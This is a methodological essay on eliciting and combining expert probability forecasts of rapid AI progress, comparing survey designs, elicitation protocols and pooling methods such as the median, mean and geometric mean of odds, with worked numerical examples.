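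Surveys on AI have asked for ranges, but seldom wide enough ones. LEAP asks forecasters for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked for the 10th, 50th and 90th. Neither set includes the outcomes that forecasters give a 1% chance. Analysts can estimate those by fitting a curve to the answers, but the curve may misrepresent what people believe. Adamczewski found a researcher in the AI Impacts survey who gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, while the curve that earlier analysts had used gave it a 99.98% chance. The same kind of error at the other end could turn a low forecast into a near-zero one, so asking about the 1% point directly is safer.

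### Conditional steps and early signs

Conditional questions help locate a disagreement. Economists in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' survey gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance on average, yet their median forecast for American economic growth in the late 2040s was 2.5% a year. Even assuming rapid progress, it was only 3.5%. Experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would exist.

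The researchers also checked whether each person's answers were consistent, and asked them to revise any that conflicted. This changed the groups' results very little. But most of the forecasts were of ordinary quantities, and an inconsistency of two percentage points matters much more when the forecast is 0.5%.

Splitting a forecast into steps can produce a near-zero answer, so survey writers should remind forecasters to judge each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. The steps also describe only one route to the event, so forecasters should add some probability for other routes.

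Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest drawing the steps as a tree, in which each question has a "yes" branch and a "no" branch. Forecasters then have to estimate the chance of an acceleration even if an earlier step fails. But a tree can push answers too high, because people tend to give an event more probability after they see its parts listed, so a few broad steps are probably safer than many narrow ones. The tree method is untested, but METR's pilot used single conditional questions, and the superforecasters' median more than doubled under one assumption.

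The first branches of a tree can serve as early signs. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock choose them with an "evidence ratio". You take forecasters' average probability of the outcome if the sign appears, subtract their average if it doesn't, and divide the difference by the typical spread of their answers. In one of their illustrations, world growth above 15% has a 45% chance if AI becomes good at software engineering by 2030, and a 10% chance otherwise. If the typical spread is 10 points, the ratio is 3.5. An unrelated event, such as a particular team winning a baseball championship, would have a ratio of about zero.

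A useful sign also needs a reasonable chance of appearing before the takeoff. If an AI system redesigned itself overnight, few people would still doubt a fast takeoff, but that is very unlikely to happen early enough to serve as a warning. A doubling of the pace over six months would be less conclusive but far more likely to appear in time. LEAP's organizers have begun to use conditional questions for risks as well, and asked many questions for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) under specific scenarios for AI progress.

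### Procedures from other fields

Engineers, ecologists and health researchers have standard procedures for getting estimates from experts when data are scarce. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts first write down privately the lowest and highest values they find plausible, and then the values in between. A facilitator shows the group the probability curve for each expert's answers, and the experts discuss why they differ. Finally, they agree on one curve that an impartial observer of the discussion might reasonably believe. Starting with the extremes makes experts less likely to overlook them. But because the experts must agree, a confident majority may talk a lone dissenter out of giving weight to a fast takeoff.

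In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts answer privately, see each other's anonymous answers, discuss them, and then answer privately again. The organizers combine the second answers, so the experts don't have to agree. In tests on geopolitical and environmental questions, the second answers were generally more accurate than the first. Discussion may help less with AI takeoff. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the skeptics and the concerned experts barely changed their forecasts over eight weeks of discussion.

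Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that weights experts' forecasts by how well they do on a test. The experts give ranges for questions from their own field whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn. More weight goes to experts whose ranges are narrow but still contain the truth about as often as they should. When Cooke and a colleague re-analyzed 33 studies of this kind, the weighted forecasts beat a plain average in 26, on a score that combines calibration with narrowness. But the advantage came from narrowness. On questions held back for testing, the weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than the plain average, which is worrying if you care mostly about the far end of the range.

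For AI, the exam could consist of predicting benchmark results that nobody has published yet. METR's pilot included a similar set of general-knowledge questions, which the researchers used to compare accurate participants with less accurate ones, but with 18 participants the comparison can't show much.

None of these procedures will have a track record on takeoff speed until forecasts about it resolve. IDEA looks like the best fit because it lets forecasters correct misreadings of the question without making them agree on the answer.

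### A worked questionnaire

Suppose a capabilities index has been rising by 15 points a year. The question is whether, by the end of 2031, it will rise by at least 45 points in each of two consecutive years. Requiring two such years rules out a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. A hypothetical forecaster answers as follows.

1. First answer. The forecaster thinks trends usually continue and writes 0.5%.

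2. The same answer as "1 in X". The forecaster sees a list of events that runs from common to very rare, and writes 1 in 1,000, which is 0.1%. The two answers conflict. After comparing them, the forecaster settles on 1 in 500 and lowers the forecast to 0.2%.

3. The range. The forecaster now considers the fastest pace that the index will keep up for two years running. It has an even chance of exceeding 1.3 times the old pace, a 5% chance of exceeding 2.5 times and a 1% chance of exceeding 4 times. A smooth curve through the last two points gives about a 2.7% chance of exceeding 3 times. The forecaster realizes that the earlier answers were really about an explosion in the whole economy, which isn't part of the question, and moves to 2.7%.

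4. Conditional steps. The forecaster gives AI a 40% chance of doing month-long research projects better than people by the end of 2029. If it does, the acceleration has a 15% chance, and if it doesn't, 1%. The total is 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 1%, or 6.6%.

5. What could prevent it. The forecaster notices that the 15% assumed ever more spending on computing power. That has only a 60% chance of continuing, and if it stops, the 15% falls to 3%. The average of the two cases is 10.2%, so the total falls to 0.4 × 10.2% + 0.6 × 1%, or 4.7%.

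6. The chance of being wrong. The forecaster sees a 10% chance that this whole way of thinking is badly mistaken. In that case, the forecaster would fall back on 8%, the superforecasters' median for METR's similar question. The result is 0.9 × 4.7% + 0.1 × 8%, or 5%.

7. An early sign. The forecaster names one to watch for, a gain of more than 15 points in the next six months. This has a 60% chance if the acceleration is coming and a 15% chance if it isn't. If the sign appears, the forecast should rise from 5% to 17%. If it doesn't, the forecast should fall to 2.4%.

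The forecaster's final answer is ten times the first, although two steps lowered it. Most of the rise came from step 3, where the forecaster discovered a misreading, which is a good reason to change a forecast. A rise that came only from reading a longer list of possibilities would be much less convincing.

The same questionnaire can produce a near-zero answer. A second forecaster might put the chance that AI manages the research projects at 5%, and the chance of the acceleration at 3% if it does and 0.05% if it doesn't, for a total of about 0.2%. To stay near that figure in step 6, the second forecaster has to be almost certain that the reasoning is right. If they give it a 1% chance of being wrong and use the same fallback of 8%, the answer rises to about 0.3%, and with a 10% chance it rises to about 1%. Other people can then argue about the 5%, which is much easier to discuss than a bare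 0.2%.

### Do these questions just push people upward?

One objection is that anyone who spends an hour thinking about an acceleration will find it more likely. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock themselves warn that people overweight tiny probabilities once a question draws attention to them. The questionnaire above mentions the acceleration repeatedly, so its 5% could partly result from that attention.

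One control is a mirror-image questionnaire about a sudden slowdown, with the same number of steps and the same amount of detail. The question would be whether, by the end of 2031, the index will rise by less than 5 points (a third of the old pace) in each of two consecutive years. Forecasters would estimate the chance that investment collapses or training data run out, and then consider what could keep progress going anyway. Half of the forecasters should get the slowdown questionnaire first. A separate, randomly chosen group should get both questions without the steps.

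If the long version raises forecasts of an acceleration but not of a slowdown, attention to a named event isn't the whole cause. If it raises both, the steps may inflate the probability of every outcome they describe, or the plain forecasts may have given steady progress too much probability and both extremes too little. The mirror-image question can't distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers can use questions with known answers to test whether the long version improves forecasts. For example, they could ask how often a country's economic growth has tripled and stayed that high for two years. They can calculate the answer from past records, and most forecasters won't know it. Suppose the true figure is 1%, and forecasters say 0.5% in the plain version and 5% in the long one. The long version has made their answers less accurate, which is a reason to distrust its effect on AI forecasts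 too. If the long version instead brings their answers close to 1%, that is some evidence in its favor, although countries' growth is an imperfect stand-in for AI.

Forecasts of the next few months of AI progress would be a closer test. They resolve quickly, and the organizers can choose outcomes with about a 10% chance, which happen often enough to check the forecasts against. The organizers should score both versions with the logarithmic rule, since the Brier score barely penalizes errors in probabilities near zero.

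Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock rightly reject pushing forecasts upward, which some people would welcome because missing a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm. If forecasters quietly add a safety margin, and the officials who use the forecast add another, nobody knows what the number means. The extra caution belongs in the decision, where people can see it and argue about its size.

Long questionnaires also tire forecasters, and tired forecasters give careless answers. The economic survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues took people eight hours on average. It would make sense to try the steps separately on different groups first, and to drop any that don't improve accuracy on the questions with known answers.

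## How to combine forecasts without losing the minority view

Suppose five forecasters answer a carefully worded question about a threefold acceleration of AI research, and their probabilities are 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 30%. Common methods of pooling these answers into a single probability give results from 0.26% to 8.3%, so the choice of method can determine whether the group's forecast looks near-zero or just low.

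The median is the middle answer, 1%. The mean is the total divided by five, 8.3%. For the geometric mean of odds, you convert each probability to odds, multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root, and convert the result back to a probability, which gives 1.9%. Some researchers then extremize the result, which means pushing it further from 50%, for example by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the 1.9% becomes 0.26%. The table also shows what happens when one forecaster changes their answer.

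| Method | Original answers | Lowest answer becomes 0 | Highest answer becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Mean | 8.3% | 8.3% | 20.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.9% | 0 | 3.4% |
| The same, extremized by 1.5 | 0.26% | 0 | 0.64% |

If one forecaster answers zero, the geometric mean of odds is zero, because it multiplies everyone's odds together. The arithmetic mean falls by only 0.02 percentage points. The median doesn't change, but it also stays at 1% when the most worried forecaster raises their forecast to 90%.

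AI Impacts' 2023 survey shows the same effect. Asked how likely it was that machines would be able to do every occupation within ten years, the median researcher answered 0%, but Adamczewski gives the mean as 6%, and about one in seven answered 10% or more. A report that quotes only the median makes the whole field look dismissive of the possibility.

### Why the forecasters disagree

The best method depends on why the forecasters disagree. If all five have the same evidence and make random errors in judging it, pooling works by canceling the errors. The geometric mean of odds and the median both do this well if each person is as likely to double the odds as to halve them. The arithmetic mean comes out too high, because an error can raise a small probability by many percentage points but can't push it below zero. But the highest answer here is 300 times the lowest, and random error alone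 probably doesn't explain a gap that large.

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) shows why an average forecast is usually too cautious when the forecasters have different evidence. In one version of the paper's model, two experts begin by treating every success rate as equally likely, and each privately sees two trials. If all four trials succeed, each expert puts the chance of another success at 3/4, following Laplace's rule. Someone who had seen all four trials would say 5/6. The average of the two forecasts is still 3/4, because both forecasts include the same cautious starting point and the average counts it twice. If the experts had watched the same two trials, 3/4 would be right.

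The forecasters may instead have rival models. One thinks a shortage of computing power will prevent an acceleration, while another thinks automated researchers will find a way around the shortage. If you give each of the five models an equal chance of being the right one, the probability of the acceleration is the mean, 8.3%. The forecaster at 30% contributes 6 percentage points of that, and the one at 10% contributes 2. Lowering the other three forecasts to zero would only reduce the mean to 8%. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean on these grounds.

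Disagreements about takeoff mostly look like this. METR's experts and superforecasters still disagreed when asked to assume that AI could replace human researchers. In the adversarial collaboration, eight weeks of sharing evidence hardly narrowed the gap between the skeptics and the concerned experts. If the gap had come from separate evidence or careless judgment, the collaboration should have narrowed it more. The mean therefore seems the best single number for takeoff questions.

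When probabilities are near zero, though, one bad forecast can dominate the mean. If 50 forecasters say 0.1% and a careless one says 50%, the mean is 1.1%. In a lottery example from a reader of the online essay, nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is 1 in 100, which would make the tickets an excellent investment. Another reader replied with a case where the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate how likely you are to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine guess from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million, while the tenth looks it up and finds that every known variant of the COVID-19 virus contains it. The numbers are the same in both cases, so you have to read the forecasters' reasons to judge whether the outlier is right.

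### When extremizing helps

Jonathan Baron and colleagues give two arguments for extremizing in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). The first is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 100%, so random errors push the mean, but not the median, towards 50%. The second argument also applies to the median and the geometric mean of odds. Forecasters know that they have only part of the available evidence, so they give less extreme probabilities, but the group as a whole has more evidence than any of its members.

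Extremizing has a good record on geopolitical questions. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) applied a version of extremizing to the forecasts of more than 1,300 people about 69 events, and this version beat several widely used methods. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues) found that extremizing the mean cut the average Brier score from 0.098 to 0.061 on 462 questions with about 500 forecasters each. But pushing the mean all the way to 0 or 100% would have been a mistake, because it was on the wrong side of 50% for about 9% of the questions.

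Powell and colleagues also developed a formula that uses the minority view. When a small group strongly disagrees with everyone else, the distribution of answers becomes lopsided. The formula measures this and shifts the pooled forecast towards the minority, by an amount that depends on how often such minorities were right on past questions. This cut the average score by another quarter, to 0.046. On 500 general-knowledge statements the gain was smaller, from 0.107 to 0.098. In both cases the minority tended to know something the others didn't, perhaps because a few people had found decisive evidence.

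However, the formula wouldn't preserve the minority view in the five-forecaster example. It compares how lopsided the answers are with what is normal for answers with the same mean and spread. Answers near zero normally have a long tail on the high side, and these five are less lopsided than normal, so the formula would lower the forecast. Five answers are also too few to measure lopsidedness reliably.

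For AI, the most serious problem is shared evidence. Forecasters read the same benchmark scores and METR reports, so five of them may have little more evidence than one. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that shared information reduces how much the average forecast should be extremized, and can even mean that it should be made less extreme. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity*, likewise find that the right amount of extremizing rises with the diversity of the group's information. They also point out that researchers usually choose the amount by testing it on past events, which is difficult for an event that can happen only once.

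Extremizing does even more harm when forecasters share a bias. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, and it happened. Extremizing their forecast by a factor of 1.5 would have lowered it to 0.36%.

#### Extreme compared with what?

Extremizing from 50% makes little sense for a rare event. Lichtendahl and colleagues give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain is more extreme there than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. They therefore measure how extreme a forecast is by its distance from the base rate.

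This can reverse the result in the example. If the base rate for an acceleration is 1%, the geometric mean of odds (1.9%) is above it, so extremizing by 1.5 away from the base rate raises the forecast to 2.5% instead of lowering it to 0.26%. If the base rate is 5%, the same step lowers the forecast to 1.1%.

The base rate matters even more if the five forecasters really do have entirely separate evidence. Bayes' rule then gives the pooled odds:

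pooled odds = base odds × (odds₁ ÷ base odds) × … × (odds₅ ÷ base odds)

The five answers combine to 19% if the base rate is 1%, but to 0.03% if it is 5%. Nobody knows the base rate for a threefold acceleration of AI research to within a factor of five, and AI forecasters' evidence overlaps heavily, so extremizing a takeoff forecast is a bad idea.

### The case for the geometric mean of odds

People who favor the geometric mean of odds don't want to lose the information in very low forecasts. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% and 10%, then 0.1% and 10%. One expert's forecast is ten times lower in the second pair, but the arithmetic mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The larger change is appropriate if the expert at 0.1% has strong evidence.

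The geometric mean of odds is also consistent with Bayes' rule, because it gives the same result whether you update each forecast before pooling or pool first and then update. Suppose all five forecasters learn of a finding that is 20 times as likely if an acceleration is coming as if it isn't. The geometric mean of odds gives 27% in either order, while the mean of the probabilities gives 37% if you update first and 64% if you pool first.

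This seemingly serious defect in the mean comes from keeping the weights equal. If the forecasters have rival models, the finding also shows whose model is better, because the forecaster at 30% expected it more than the one at 0.1% did. Updating each forecast and then averaging them with equal weights ignores that information. If you also shift weight towards the models that better predicted the finding, you get 64% whether you average before or after updating. Someone who uses the mean therefore has to adjust the weights as evidence comes in.

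The geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%, as *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows with three experts and three outcomes. In a version adapted to AI, one expert gives 50% to fast progress, another 50% to steady progress, and the third 50% to slow progress. All three give 25% to each of their other two outcomes. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. The median is worse, giving each outcome 25%, for a total of 75%. Only the mean adds up to 100%, which is why *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports averages for its scenarios and medians for most other questions. You can rescale the other results to reach 100%, but then the forecast for fast progress depends on whether the survey also asked about the other outcomes.

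A forecaster can assign a very low probability without having strong evidence. In the essay's example, someone is about to flip a coin 20 times, and any particular sequence has about a 1 in a million chance. If one expert gives a certain sequence that probability and another gives it 10%, the second is claiming to know something remarkable about the coin. Similarly, if forecasters start from a 1% base rate for an acceleration, one who ends up at 30% has raised the odds 42-fold, while one who ends up at 0.1% has lowered them only tenfold.

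The choice between the two means can also change a decision. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the acceleration happens, so it is worth buying at any probability above 5%. You would buy it if you used the mean of 8.3%, but not the geometric mean of 1.9%. If there is a one-in-five chance that the forecaster at 30% is right, that chance alone makes the precaution worth $60 million, however sure the others are, yet its value under the geometric mean is only $19 million.

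On ordinary questions, the geometric mean may still be more accurate. One reader of the essay reported that the geometric mean and the median far outperformed the arithmetic mean, and that data from the forecasting site Metaculus showed the same result. Another reader simulated experts who followed the same news but stopped at different times, and the geometric mean was usually more accurate there too. Every event in that simulation started at 50%, so an extreme forecast indicated more recent news, but a near-zero forecast doesn't indicate this when the event's base rate is also near zero.

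### How pooling has worked on AI questions

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in the 2022 tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. On a bell curve, that is the difference between an average participant and one who beats 84% of the others. There was weak evidence that the pooled forecasts beat a rule that predicted no change, but they didn't beat a simple extrapolation of the trend.

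This result is good evidence for pooling forecasts, but not for choosing the median over the mean, because it compares the median only with individual forecasters. It also covers all 38 resolved questions, not just the ones about AI.

Adamczewski's reanalysis of AI Impacts' 2023 survey shows how much the method of combining forecasts can change the resulting dates. Each researcher gave three points, such as a 10% chance within five years. The original analysts fitted a curve through each person's points to get a probability for every year, then took the mean of the curves. Adamczewski used more flexible curves, took the median rather than the mean, and merged the answers about tasks with those about occupations. The table shows the year in which the pooled probability of full automation reaches each level.

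| Questions and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Using more flexible curves made hardly any difference, but replacing the mean with the median mattered much more. The median is lower than the mean in the early years and higher in the later ones, so it makes the group look more certain about when automation will come. A forecast of sudden progress in the near future depends on the early years, where the median obscures the forecasts of the people who expect it.

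Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is an improvement. The median's advantage is that it gives the same answer whether you pool the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. The geometric mean of odds was unusable because, for nearly every year, many of the curves were practically at 0 or 100%. You can avoid this by raising every zero to some minimum, but then the minimum largely determines the result. In the five-forecaster example, replacing the zero with 0.1% gives 1.9%, and replacing it with one in a million gives 0.5%. For AI Impacts' data, the mean roughly matched a geometric mean of odds calculated after raising every answer below 10% to 10% and lowering every answer above 90% to 90%, which illustrates how little the mean changes when an answer moves from 5% to 0.1%.

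When a group has two camps, the median can depend on who agreed to take part. The adversarial collaboration had eleven skeptics, with a median of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe, and eleven concerned experts, with a median of 20%. If everyone had given their camp's median, one extra skeptic would make the overall median 0.12%, and one extra concerned expert would make it 20%. The mean would stay close to 10% either way.

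### Weighting forecasters by their record

Giving more weight to forecasters with better track records would not have reliably raised or lowered the tournament's long-term forecasts, because accuracy was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-term risks. In a small group, this weighting can still change the result a lot, and the change is mostly luck unless accuracy on short-term questions predicts accuracy about takeoff. When the most accurate of the five forecasters gets half the weight and the others share the rest, the mean is 5.2% if that person is the one at 0.1%, and 16% if it is the one at 30%.

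A track record on AI questions might be more relevant than a general one. Domain experts gave Olympiad gold an 8.6% chance and superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so a Bayesian who had trusted both groups equally would now favor the experts by nearly four to one. Treating all four AI benchmarks as independent would raise that ratio to about 65 to one, which is far too strong because they aren't. On METR's question about a threefold acceleration, superforecasters said 8% and experts said 20%. Equal weights give 14%, four-to-one weights about 18%, and 65-to-one weights nearly 20%.

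The weights make little difference there, and the argument for them is weak. METR's experts were a different group from the tournament's, and predicting a test score is different from predicting a change in the pace of research. Even on geopolitical questions with plenty of past data, Powell and colleagues got better results from everyone's extremized forecasts than from the average forecast of the five people with the best records. Equal weights are a sensible default for takeoff, perhaps with test questions on AI to identify people who are badly calibrated.

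### What to publish

Survey organizers should publish every answer, without names if necessary, so that other people can pool them differently. Adamczewski could reanalyze AI Impacts' survey only because the individual answers were available. If organizers can't publish every answer, they should give the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, the number of people who answered zero, and the number who answered 10% or more.

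The summary should give the mean next to the median. For the example, it could read: "Five forecasters gave probabilities from 0.1% to 30%, with a median of 1% and a mean of 8.3%. Two of the five gave at least 10%." This shows readers that not everyone has dismissed the idea, despite the low median. When the mean is several times the median, the organizers should also publish the reasons behind the highest forecasts, because readers can't tell a careless answer from an important insight by the numbers alone.

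The two numbers should appear together, because people who cite them may otherwise repeat only one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited AI Impacts' survey and found seven that reported the forecasts for tasks or occupations. Six of those gave only the forecast for tasks, which has much earlier dates. Adamczewski also recommends showing the range of the middle half of the answers. For full automation by 2048, that range runs from 1% to 60%, so a quarter of the researchers gave a probability below 1% and another quarter above 60%.

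*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* already does much of this. It shows the spread of the experts' forecasts and combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people. Disagreement accounts for 51% of the total variation, so a chart of one typical expert's uncertainty would leave out about half of it. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected a top score of 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, but the report also showed that 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. The score had reached 94% by September 2026, so the minority was right, and readers of the report could have known about its view. Minority forecasts will often be wrong, though, and high forecasts that fail are rarely written about.

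Surveys also differ in how they combine forecasts, so comparisons between them need care. LEAP's figures for how much AI will matter by 2040 are averages, while most figures from METR and the 2022 tournament are medians. Some of the apparent rise in superforecasters' expectations could come from that difference.

### Errors that everyone shares

No pooling method can remove an error that all the forecasters share. Suppose each person's error is the sum of a shared part and a personal part, which are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1. The average of n forecasts then has a typical error of √(1 + 1/n), which is 1.41 for one forecaster, 1.10 for five and 1.005 for a hundred. Adding 95 people to a panel of five reduces the error by only about 8%, and even a panel of millions would have an error of about 1.

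Close agreement between forecasters can make a shared error harder to notice. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave almost the same forecast of METR's time horizon, but if both groups extrapolated the same outdated trend, one group's forecast added almost no information to the other's.

In the five-forecaster example, the median, the mean and the geometric mean of odds cannot exceed the highest forecast, 30%. If all five forecasters have overlooked the same route to an acceleration and the real chance is 50%, all three methods give too low a number, and extremizing away from 50% lowers it further. A sixth forecaster who reads the same sources would probably make the same mistake. Recruiting someone who works from a different model would be more useful, as would publishing a plain extrapolation of the trend beside the pooled forecast, so that readers can see where the group departs from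 it and ask why.
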